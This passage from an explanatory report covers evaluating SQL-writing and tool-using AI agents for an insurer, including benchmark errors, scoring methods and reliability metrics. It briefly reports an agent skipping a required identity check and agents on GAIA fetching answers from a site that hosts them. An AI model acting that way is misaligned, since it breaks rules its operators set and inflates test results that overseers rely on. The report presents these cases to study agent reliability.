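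The cause of the perfect score is harder to identify. Bodo's software had examined every column in advance and described its contents. For each question, the system made about eleven calls to a language model, compared three candidate queries and took the result they agreed on. Bodo also moved the data to a different database program, and the questions were public before Bodo ran the test. The system cost about 1.5 cents per question, so the expense of the extra calls need not deter an insurer.

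These tests suggest that the insurer should first write down its definitions, then decide how strictly to limit the model to them. The document in Cube's test was only a few pages long and helped all three models. Restriction matters more if the insurer uses a weak model or if a single wrong figure would be costly.

### Fewer ready-made tools

Some builders report the opposite, that agents do better with fewer tools. *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, from the web-hosting company Vercel, describes d0, an internal assistant much like the insurer's, which answers staff questions by writing SQL. d0 had 17 tools, including one for finding links between tables and one for checking syntax. In December 2025 Vercel reported replacing them with two. One runs any command in a sandbox, so that the model can search files, and the other runs SQL.

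Vercel compared the two versions on five questions. The old version answered four and the new one all five, and the average time fell from 275 to 77 seconds. Much of that drop comes from one question, on which the old version spent 724 seconds before failing. Without that question, the new version is about 2.6 times as fast, not the 3.5 times Vercel reports. One extra success in five questions is too little evidence for a claim about accuracy.

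The old version could already write its own SQL, so Vercel did not compare approved queries with free ones. It removed the helpers around the query but kept the definitions, which are in the semantic layer files that the new version searches. Vercel writes that the change only worked because these files were already good documentation, and that with messy data "you'll just get faster bad queries". This fits Cube's result quite well.

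The idea that a model only needs a command line did not hold up well in a follow-up test. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) compared three agents on questions about software bug reports and proposed code changes. Braintrust, which makes software for testing AI systems, did the work with help from Vercel. In the first run, an agent that queried a database with SQL answered every question correctly. An agent with simple tools for reading and searching files scored 63.0%, and one that searched files from the command line scored 52.7% at more than six times the SQL agent's cost.

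Some of that gap came from faults in the test. Goyal's team found five questions with wrong or ambiguous expected answers and some file commands that timed out, and fixing these narrowed the gap. In the end, the most reliable agent had both SQL and the command line. It often ran a query and then searched the files to check the result, which took about twice as many tokens as SQL alone. An insurer's assistant could check its free queries in a similar way, for example by comparing a total with an existing report.

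Long lists of tools do cause errors, though. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong inputs, especially when tools have similar names. In Anthropic's internal tests with large collections of tools, letting the model search for a tool instead of reading every description raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49% to 74%, and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. If the insurer's menu grows from twelve reports to 300, a search step could help without giving the model more freedom.

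### Code in place of single tool calls

A model usually requests tools one at a time in a fixed format called JSON, but it can instead write a short program that makes the calls. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) made an early case for this approach, which it called CodeAct. For most of the models it tested, code did at least as well as JSON or plain text.

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, repeated the comparison with 14 newer models on 309 tasks. The authors work for the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Code did better than JSON for ten models, equally well for one, and worse for three. Here are six of the 14:

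| Model | JSON calls (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Each score has a margin of error of four to five points. Among the models that improved, only GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra gained enough that the margins don't overlap, and both started unusually low. With code, Sol scored about the same as GPT-4o did with ordinary calls. Three models did worse because they wrote the symbols for a line break instead of an actual line break, so most of their programs longer than one line crashed.

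Patel and colleagues also tested 52 tasks that need a chain of calls. Using code instead of JSON raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 80.8% to 96.2%, but seven of the 14 models did worse with code. The tools were stand-ins that only recorded their inputs, so when a call depended on an earlier result, a model writing code had to work out that result itself. A model can do this for the area of a square, but not for last quarter's claims, which exist only in the database.

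Code had a clearer advantage when a task needed many separate calls. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop calls when one step needed around 70, but with code it still made all 100. An insurer that wants the same figure for each of 100 branches would do better with a loop in code.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) found larger gains with three openly available models. (MCP is a common standard for connecting models to tools.) Writing code raised the success rate by 13 points for Qwen and 19 for Nemotron, while Gemma's gain of 2.5 points could be due to chance. Writing code also cut token use by 70–90%. In another set-up, a small trained model first reduced the list of tools to two or three, and the main model then made ordinary JSON calls. This raised Nemotron's success rate by 20 points, so at least for that model, shortening the tool list helped about as much as writing code.

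For Anthropic's models, the main benefit seems to be lower cost. When Anthropic launched programmatic tool calling in 2025, it reported small gains in accuracy, such as from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal search test, but didn't say how many tasks it had used. Its current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, reports 38% fewer input tokens and no change in accuracy on a project-management test with 75 tools. On simulated customer-service tasks with one or two calls per turn, scores also stayed the same, and costs rose by about 8%. The exception was web research, where scores improved by an average of 11%.

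In the tests comparing code with JSON, people had prepared the tools, and writing code mainly gave the model more freedom to combine them. The insurer can give its assistant this freedom without allowing free SQL. The assistant could write a program that requests the reviewed claims-paid measure for each branch and lists the branches that exceeded their budgets. Every payment total would come from a reviewed definition, although the comparison with the budget could still contain a bug. This approach helps less when the manager asks why claims jumped, because the model has to read each result before choosing the next call.

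## How an error in a self-written query is counted

An insurer that lets its assistant write queries needs to know how many of them are wrong. Researchers usually measure this by execution accuracy, which compares each query's result with the result of a reference query. It is easy to compute, but it passes some wrong queries and fails some correct ones. The reference queries also contain many mistakes.

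### Execution accuracy step by step

1. An expert writes a reference query for each question in the test.
2. The model reads the question, usually with a description of the tables, and writes its own query.
3. Software runs both queries on the same copy of the database.
4. The software compares the two results. The order of the rows matters only if the question asks for a ranking. The model gets one point if the results are the same and none if they differ.
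5. The points, divided by the number of questions, give the score.

If R(q, D) stands for the result of running query q on database D, the model gets its point when

R(model's query, D) = R(reference query, D)

The software ignores how the query is written, which is sensible because most questions have many correct queries. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 550 questions about six invented company databases. GPT-4o's queries returned the reference result for 56% of the questions, but only about 3% had the same text as the reference query.

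The last step hides a choice, because some queries crash and return nothing. Mishra and colleagues' 227 hardest questions show how much depends on whether these count:

| GPT-4o's prompt | Queries that ran | Right | Right, as a share of those that ran | Right, as a share of all 227 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hints about the tables | 201 | 115 | 57.2% | 50.7% |
| Without hints | 117 | 91 | 77.8% | 40.1% |

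Without hints, GPT-4o had to guess table and column names, and the database rejected almost half of its queries. Mishra and colleagues think the queries that ran were mostly the simpler ones. Leaving out the rejected queries makes the worse set-up look 20 points better, so an insurer should include every question it asked in the denominator.

### A premium counted three times

Suppose a manager asks how much premium the insurer collects from customers who have made a claim. One customer pays €1,000 a year and has made three claims. The model links the policies to the claims and adds up the premiums:

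```sql
SELECT SUM(policies.premium)
FROM policies
JOIN claims ON claims.policy_id = policies.policy_id;
```

The link produces one row for each claim, and each row repeats the premium:

| Policy | Premium (€) | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | Burst pipe |
| A | 1,000 | Storm |
| A | 1,000 | Theft |

The query returns €3,000. The database gives no error, because summing this column is valid SQL. This is the fan-out that a semantic layer prevents.

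A tripled premium is easy to spot for one customer but not in a total. If 10,000 customers with similar premiums have made a claim, and 500 of them have made two, the total is only 5% too high. A model may try to correct for the repeated rows by adding up only distinct premiums, but this is also wrong, because two customers who both pay €1,000 then count as one.

Execution accuracy detects this error only if the test data contains a customer with more than one claim. If every customer has made just one, the faulty query returns the right total and is counted as correct.

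In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found a real case of this in BIRD. A question asked for the slowest driver on a certain lap, but the database stored lap times as text, which sorts 11 minutes before 2 minutes. The existing data did not expose the mistake, so they added a driver who took just over 11 minutes. They had to change the data in this way for six of the 100 questions they corrected or confirmed.

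People also make silent errors when they write queries by hand. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 BIRD questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Ten used a commercial assistant that runs on GPT-4o, and ten wrote their own queries.

| Outcome of 120 answers in each group | With the assistant | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55 | 77 |
| Wrong, but ran and looked plausible | 34 | 26 |
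| Error message | 11 | 12 |
| Empty result | 5 | 2 |
| No answer | 11 | 1 |
| Wrong, but unclear how it looked to the user | 4 | 2 |

The groups are too small to show that the assistant made people less accurate, and one participant's session accounts for all 11 missing answers in the first column. But in both groups, more than half of the wrong answers were silent. One question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten assistant users searched for any name containing "Adam", which also finds Douglas Adams, and got 39 instead of 21. They could see the query and knew how to read SQL, so claims managers probably won't catch many errors of this kind even if they are shown the query.

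### Right answers that score nothing

The opposite fault is at least as common. In *AIM-Text-to-SQL Benchmark*, Sarı tested more than 80 models on 759 BIRD questions in late 2026. One question asked which state Mercer University is in. Muse Spark Open and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both returned Georgia, along with the university's name and city. Neither got a point, because the reference result had only one column.

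Two other models searched for any institution with "Mercer" in its name and also returned a community college in New Jersey. Execution accuracy scores all four models zero, which is the right score for these two.

Strict scoring can badly distort a result. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the reference on 211 of 679 questions, or 31.1%. A panel of three language models then reviewed most of its misses. The panel accepted 154 as equivalent to the reference, and in another 117 cases it accepted the model's query and rejected the reference, which raised the score to 71.0%. That figure may be too high, because the panel reviewed only failed answers, so it could only add points, and no person independently checked all its verdicts.

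Whether an extra column matters depends on who or what receives the result. A manager can ignore it, but a program written to read a single number may stop working.

### Mistakes in the reference answers

Jin and Zhu's audit, from January 2026, examined the reference answers in BIRD and in the harder Spider 2.0-Snow. They worked in three steps:

1. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 model examined each question and its reference query. It ran up to 30 rounds of small test queries on the database, then wrote a report on any fault it found.
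2. Two of the researchers independently checked every fault the agent had reported. When they disagreed, all four discussed the case.
3. The researchers looked for the same kinds of fault in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added faults from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise.

They found faults in 263 of 498 BIRD questions (52.8%) and in 76 of 121 Spider questions (62.8%). In both collections, the most common cause was that the reference query's writers had misunderstood the data. Four Spider queries contained links that repeated rows, the same mistake that tripled the premium. Another four ended a period at the first moment of its last day, which leaves out almost all of that day. The insurer's query for July to September avoids this by selecting payments before 1 October.

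A question can be faulty even when its reference query is correct. In 78 of the 263 BIRD cases, the question itself was ambiguous, sometimes in addition to another fault. For seven Spider questions, the model had to remove quotation marks from the result, but the question did not include that instruction. The researchers did not check every question that the agent had passed, so they may have missed some faults.

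The exact share is therefore uncertain. Sarı had five language models review a different selection of BIRD questions, and a majority of the models rejected 31% of the reference queries. Jin and Zhu could check only 121 of the 547 Spider questions, because only those had a public reference query. Spider's makers have since updated their reference queries.

To see what the faults do to scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 BIRD questions at random, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 publicly available systems on both versions. Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. These are some of the changes in rank:

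| System | Rank on original questions | Rank on corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

The ranks exaggerate the effect somewhat, because many systems had similar scores. GSR fell nine places even though its score rose slightly. But the scores also changed a lot. CHESS went from 62% to 81%, and for the average system the corrections changed the verdict on 24 of the 100 questions. A company choosing the top system from the original list would have chosen the one that ranks seventh on the corrected questions.

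The audit also weakens one of the results for templates. Jivani and colleagues tested their template system on BIRD, with templates made from expert-written queries. If such a query is wrong, forcing the model to follow its template reproduces the mistake and earns a point, which may account for part of the gain from enforcement. A similar doubt applies to the 94% that Kim and colleagues' agent scored on Spider2-snow, because where a reference is wrong, a system has to make the same mistake to score. However, they may have used the updated references.

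### A different query with the same result

In ESQ-Bench (August 2026), Mishra and colleagues argue that a query that differs from the reference is a risk even when both return the same result, because their results may differ once the data changes. They call this silent divergence.

Their automatic measure flags almost any passing query whose text differs from the reference. It flagged 92–99% of GPT-4o's passing queries, depending on question difficulty. Their abstract gives 73–99%, but the lower figure is a share of all queries that ran. An insurer cannot use a warning that applies to nearly every correct answer to decide which ones to distrust. When they applied a stricter test to four questions designed to expose the problem, they confirmed no divergence.

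Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tested the idea further in *DRL*, another of their papers from that month. They gave three models questions built around known traps and collected 176 of the models' queries that had matched the reference. For most of the traps, they then inserted an empty cell into the data and reran both the model's query and the reference query.

| Trap | Matching queries | Counted as diverging |
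|---|---|---|
| Excluding items on a list that contains an empty value | 63 | 56 |
| Sorting by a column with an empty cell | 16 | 13 |
| Subtracting one list from another | 30 | 23 |
| Linking to a table where a match is missing | 21 | 15 |
| Adding up a column with an empty cell | 46 | 0 |
| All | 176 | 107 |

The count of 56 in the first row is doubtful. For this trap the authors inserted nothing and, as they describe the test, counted a query as diverging if it returned the same result on the original data as a deliberately wrong query. But all 63 queries had already matched the reference. If a query also matched the wrong query, then the wrong query and the reference returned the same result on that data, and the reference itself would have failed the test.

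Without that row, 51 of 113 queries (45%) diverged. This is still a lot, but the questions were designed as traps, and some differences may be harmless, such as whether empty cells come first or last in a sorted list.

The last row concerns the main example in ESQ-Bench, a sum that does not first replace empty cells with zero. SQL skips empty cells when it adds up a column, so the replacement changes the result only if every cell is empty, when the plain query returns a blank and the modified one returns 0. Mishra and colleagues treat the modified version as safer, and their software makes the replacement automatically. At an insurer, this could itself create a silent error. If nobody has entered the amounts for a customer's claims yet, someone could mistake the 0 for the actual total, while a blank would prompt them to ask why.

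Their claim therefore holds for some kinds of query, but running the queries on changed data is a better way to find them than comparing their wording. The insurer could keep a second copy of its test database with some edge cases added, such as a customer with three claims, another with none, an empty amount, and a payment on the last afternoon of the quarter. A query's results should match the reference's on both copies. Getting the references right matters more, though. In Jin and Zhu's sample, 48 of the 100 questions needed some correction but only six needed new data, and the new data barely changed the ranking.

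### Fifty failures checked by hand

In the DRL paper, GPT-4o failed 471 of 1,000 questions about the same six databases, and 382 of the failing queries ran without an error message. Mishra and colleagues read a random sample of 50 of these and judged 40 to be real errors.

| What they found | Queries |
|---|---|
| Extra or missing columns | 17 |
| Wrong table or subject area | 6 |
| No sorting or limit, so that a question about the top few returned other rows | 6 |
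| A similar but wrong column, such as the region's name instead of its code | 5 |
| A link that dropped items with a count of zero | 3 |
| Wrong grouping | 2 |
| Wrong number of levels in a hierarchy | 1 |
| Not a real error | 10 |

The paper describes nine of the last ten. In three, the question could be read as asking for a list or a count, and the model gave a list. One answer differed from the reference only in rounding. In another, the reference query returned nothing because it filtered for orders with the status "COMPLETED", which apparently does not occur in the data, so the model's answer was more plausible.

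The count of 40 real errors follows Mishra and colleagues in treating an extra column as a real error, but Sarı's panel accepted extra columns in the Mercer question. A missing column is a real error either way, but the paper does not report how many of the 17 queries had extra columns and how many had missing ones. The number of real errors in the sample is therefore between 23 and 40.

This makes a large difference to the score. GPT-4o got 52.9% on the 1,000 questions. If a fifth of the 382 failures were fine, its correct score would be about 60.5%. If all the column differences were harmless too, it would be about 73.5%. The three models in the test were less than one point apart. Nobody checked the 529 passing queries by hand, and some may be wrong.

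### Scores of late-2026 models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models make fewer mistakes. On ESQ-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 64.9% of all 550 questions right, against 55.8% for GPT-4o. Sarı's test has more recent models, and its main score leaves out the questions with rejected references:

| Model | Right | Questions scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 444 | 506 | 87.8% |
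| Claude Fable 5.2 | 446 | 516 | 86.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 407 | 518 | 78.6% |
| Muse Ember | 196 | 475 | 41.3% |

Even the best model got about one question in eight wrong by this measure, though some of those misses may be harmless differences in columns. The score also excludes questions for which the model chose the wrong one of 11 databases, although a number from the wrong database is just as wrong to a user. Sarı's panel kept 523 references, so Opus 5.5's score omits 17 questions. Counting those as errors lowers the score to 84.9%.

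The models answered different sets of questions and ran in different software, so small differences between their results mean little. The questions are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

An insurer's own database is probably harder to query than BIRD's databases, which have about seven tables on average. The invented insurance database in the DRL test has 168, and GPT-4o got 43.4% on it, its lowest score of the six. A late-2026 model would surely do better, but Sarı's results do not show by how much.

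### The insurer's own measure

An insurer can use public scores to shortlist models, but it has to measure the error rate on its own questions and data. It should start with questions that staff have asked, drawn at random from the assistant's logs and from several months of requests to analysts. Some of these will have no answer in the database, and the test should include them too, because the right response is to refuse.

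The people responsible for the data should then write the accepted answers. For claims paid, that might be the head of claims accounting. ESQ-Bench's procedure is a good model. One person writes the reference query, describes the intended result in plain words, including what to do with empty cells and whether the first and last days count, and adds a plausible wrong query. A second person writes a query from the question and description alone. If the two disagree, they revise the question or mark it as ambiguous. The insurer should also check that the wrong query gives a different result from the reference query on its test data, and list the harmless variations it will accept, such as an extra column.

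A second author is not enough to prevent errors. BIRD's makers had two people work independently and an expert review the result, and errors still remained. An automated reviewer can find some of the errors that people miss. Jin and Zhu's agent, one such reviewer, cost between $0.44 and $1.11 per question, so checking 200 questions would cost roughly $90 to $220. Between a tenth and a sixth of the errors it reported were not real, so a person still has to decide which ones are.

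The scoring software also needs testing. In an early version of Mishra and colleagues' experiment, a program that tidied up the models' queries also removed needed table names. It turned `c.customer_id = o.customer_id` into `customer_id = customer_id`, which the database rejected as ambiguous. On a sample of the easier questions, only 56–60% of queries ran, compared with 93–98% after the fix. The bug had also made Claude look 4 to 10 points worse than the other two models, a gap that disappeared after the fix. An insurer can guard against such bugs by running a few queries it knows are correct through its scorer.

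When a query does turn out to be wrong, the type of error suggests what to fix:

| Type of error | Example at the insurer | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong table | Adds up reserves instead of payments | State which table to use for which question |
| Wrong link | Counts a premium once for each claim | Define the link in a semantic layer |
| Wrong filter | Uses the date the customer reported the claim | Provide a template with the payment date fixed |
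| Wrong definition | Ignores money recovered from other insurers | Have the data's owner write down the formula |
| Wrong output | Lists all branches instead of the top ten | Show the model examples of the expected result |

The insurer should also count refusals, visible failures and silent errors separately. Software can often repair visible failures by returning the error message to the model and asking for another query. In *SEMA-SQL*, Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this with queries that combine SQL and calls to a language model, and most of the errors that remained after the retries were queries that ran but did not match what the user meant. A fall in error messages is therefore weak evidence that fewer wrong figures reach staff.

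Suppose the insurer tries two assistants on the same 200 questions, all of which the database can answer:

| Outcome | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 156 | 144 |
| Refusal | 4 | 36 |
| Visible failure | 10 | 8 |
| Silent error | 30 | 12 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 78% | 72% |
| Share of delivered figures that are wrong | 16% | 8% |

A has the higher accuracy, but a figure from A is twice as likely to be wrong as one from B. B sends 32 more questions back to the analysts and delivers 18 fewer wrong figures. If an analyst needs 20 minutes per question, those refusals add almost 11 hours of work, or about 36 minutes for each silent error avoided, which is time well spent for figures that go into the accounts.

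## How errors are measured across a sequence of tool calls

An insurer can check a single query by comparing its result with a reference result. An agent that plans its own tool calls is harder to check, because every call can look fine while the sequence as a whole goes wrong. Suppose the agent has to total last quarter's home claims, write a summary and email it to the eleven regional offices. Apart from a faulty query, it can make five kinds of mistake:

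| Mistake | Example | Does the final state reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Sends the summary through the tool for writing to customers | Yes |
| Wrong argument | Sends it to an office that closed last year | Yes |
| Wrong order | Sends it first, then checks the total | Only if the total was wrong |
| Needless action | Opens customers' medical reports, which the total doesn't require | No |
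| Failure to stop | Sends the summary again after it has already gone out, or keeps running queries | The extra email, but not the extra queries |

The final state here means the records in the database and the emails that have gone out.

### Scoring the final state or the path

One way to score an agent is to check only the final state, whatever route it took. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, counts an attempt as a success if it reaches the expected final state. This is fair to an agent that adds up eleven regional totals where the test's designer would have run one national query.

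However, the final state does not show what the agent only read. SEATauBench builds on a family of tests that began with τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a company's rules. According to *CAST* (2026), only seven of the 15 tools in the retail part of τ-bench change the database. The agent can call the other eight any number of times, with or without good reason, without altering the final records.

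The alternative is to score the path by comparing the agent's calls with a reference list. In *T1-Bench* (2026), a conversation passes only if the agent has made every call on the list with the right inputs and the tools have returned the right outputs. Extra calls don't cause a failure, so an agent that met these conditions but also emailed the summary to a journalist would still pass. T1-Bench separately reports what share of the agent's calls were on the list.

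A stricter rule that allowed no extra calls would fail the agent that used eleven regional totals. Neither method is therefore enough to decide what an agent may do.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a forbidden step that leads to the right result. An airline's agent must verify a caller's identity before opening an account. A caller mentions a booking reference unprompted, so the agent skips the check and changes the booking as asked. The caller is the account holder, so the final state is correct, but someone who had guessed the reference could also have changed the booking.

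The same researchers found a real case while testing agents on GAIA, a public set of questions that require web browsing and work with files. In many runs, the agent went straight to a website that hosts the answers. A score based on the final answer counts these runs as successes.

The insurer can combine the two methods, using the final state to decide whether the agent did the job and a short list of rules to decide whether it did so acceptably: no medical reports, no email before the total has been checked, one email per office. Ordinary software can test rules like these against the log of tool calls. Rules that need judgement, such as not giving in to a customer's pleading, are harder to test. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o check such rules by reading the full record of each run, and they acknowledge that a model used this way makes mistakes.

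### How errors add up

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability e, any mistake ruins the task, and a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The probability that it gets through n steps without a mistake is

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% and ten steps, this gives 0.99^10, or 90.4%. Longer tasks fare much worse:

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
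|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% |

The formula is useful as a warning, but it predicts outcomes poorly because real mistakes tend to occur together. If the agent misunderstands "last quarter", it will put the wrong dates in every query of that task. With ten steps and a 1% error rate at each, 99% of tasks succeed if the mistakes always fall in the same tasks, and 90% succeed if no two mistakes ever fall in the same task. The formula gives 90.4%, which is close to the pessimistic end. For 100 steps the range is 0% to 99%, so the error rate per step is almost useless for predicting the outcome. The insurer should measure success on whole tasks rather than multiply rates for single steps.

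An agent can also repair some of its mistakes. If it errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs half of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.5%, and its success rate over ten steps rises from 90.4% to 95.1%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) finds that models can complete longer tasks mainly because they have become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

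To recover from a mistake, an agent has to discover it while it can still undo it. The agent can retry a query that crashes, but it has no sign that a silent error occurred, and it can't take back an email it has sent. Reid and colleagues draw a similar distinction between software, where errors surface quickly, and long-range plans, which have nothing to be checked against.

### Succeeding every time

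*τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k to measure how consistently an agent succeeds at the same task, which an average success rate does not show. Pass^k is the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks.

Programmers already used a similar-looking measure, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits code because automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. It would overstate the reliability of the insurer's agent, because a manager who asks for a figure gets one answer and can't tell whether a second attempt would have been better.

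To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for the task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

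In *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, an agent running on GPT-4o succeeded on 22.2% of the hardest version of the tasks. Its pass^3, the chance of solving a task in all three of three attempts, was 8.9%. If the agent had been equally likely to succeed on every task, pass^3 would have been about 1%, and if it had always solved the same tasks, 22.2%. The actual score fell between these values because the agent solved a few tasks reliably and others occasionally.

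### Two agents that average 80%

The insurer tests two agents. The erratic one succeeds 80% of the time on every task. The predictable one always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the other 20%.

| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass^2 | 64% | 80% |
| pass^4 | 41% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |

The predictable agent is easier to give permission to, because the insurer can withhold the tasks it fails. Suppose staff send in 100 requests a week, 20 of each of five kinds, and the predictable agent fails only on requests to compare two years. The insurer can send those 20 to an analyst, and the agent will get the other 80 right. Withholding certain kinds of request doesn't help with the erratic agent, because it will get one in five wrong whichever kinds the insurer allows.

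This only works if the insurer can recognise the failing tasks in advance. If the predictable agent fails whenever a claim has an empty amount, nobody can tell from the request which tasks will fail, and staff will get 20 wrong figures a week. Those figures will look trustworthy because they will be the same each time staff ask.

The erratic agent's one advantage is that repetition improves its accuracy. If it runs a query three times and the insurer takes the majority answer, accuracy rises from 80% to about 90%, provided the mistakes are independent. The insurer can't use this method for actions such as sending an email, because each attempt takes effect.

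Real agents are a mixture of the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its pass^4 across all the tasks would be about 35%. If it had a 50% chance on every task, its pass^4 would be 6%.

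Repeating a task under the same conditions does not test whether an agent can handle different wording or a broken tool. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) criticises τ-bench for this omission and adds tests of both. An agent that gives the right total four times out of four may still fail when a manager rewords the request as "Q3 home payouts".

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the most thorough attempt so far to measure this. They published a first version in February 2026 and a corrected version with newer models later that year. The final version covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

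The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from the airline part of τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times. They also had GPT-4o rephrase each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data that the tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

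They used these runs to calculate twelve metrics in four groups. Each metric ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column shows the lowest and highest scores among the 15 models in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the team maintains online.

| Group | Metric | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same success or failure in every run | 0.55–0.87 |
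| | Choice of actions | Same kinds of action in every run | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Same sequence in every run | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Similar cost and time in every run | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when the request is reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
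| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Higher confidence in successes than in failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | The two above combined | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to pass^k. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on a task, its score for that task is

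(2p − 1)²

and the final score is the average over all tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1. Four of one and one of the other score 0.36, and a three-two split scores 0.04.

An agent that always fails gets the maximum score for outcome consistency, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. The least accurate agent in the tracker got 16.7% of tasks right but scored 0.80 for consistency. An agent that got 50.3% right had the lowest consistency score, 0.55.

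Using only five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but it averages 0.20 over five runs because it sometimes gets the same result four or five times by chance. The erratic agent with an 80% success rate would average 0.49 instead of 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues chose this formula deliberately because they wanted to describe the runs they had observed. The February version of the paper understated consistency instead, because its formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs were not unanimous. Four readers pointed out the mistake, so consistency figures are best taken from the final version, which corrects it.

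The agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. Order hardly matters for an agent that only looks things up, but it matters a great deal when one action sends an email and another checks the total. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to reach a solution.

Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but handled rewording less well, especially on GAIA. This is a little surprising, since a broken tool seems like the bigger problem. The robustness scores compare an agent's accuracy under these conditions with its ordinary accuracy, so an agent that normally gets almost nothing right can still score high. The least accurate agent scored 0.92 for overall robustness.

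Calibration improved most, and recent models, particularly Claude models, estimate their overall success rate fairly well. Their confidence is much less reliable for identifying which tasks they got wrong. Discrimination measures this as the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score is 0.75, and on GAIA some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An insurer that sends only the agent's low-confidence answers to an analyst will therefore miss many of its mistakes.

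The main conclusion is that reliability has improved far less than accuracy over 24 months of new models. Accuracy in the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The comparison is somewhat unfair because robustness started close to its maximum and had little room to rise. Predictability was nearly twice as high for the best agent as for the worst. The conclusion is best supported for consistency, where the agents' overall scores range from 0.69 to 0.84.

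Princeton reports that the newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the two new Gemini models, were clearly more accurate than earlier models but only slightly more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In November 2026, the tracker had no results for later models.

### Why severity stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score but leave it out of overall reliability. The score is

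1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that behaves well in 99 tasks and wipes a database in the hundredth scores 0.99. If its consistency, robustness and predictability were all 0.80, including safety would lift its average to about 0.85. The agent would look better after destroying the database than if nobody had measured safety at all.

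Even the safety score can mislead on its own. An agent that breaks a minor rule in four tasks out of 100 also gets 0.99, and no insurer would treat the two alike. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat any decline in safety as a hard limit that a good score elsewhere can't offset. The insurer should also read the record of every serious violation, since there will be few. In the τ-bench runs, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which an insurer has particular reason to worry about.

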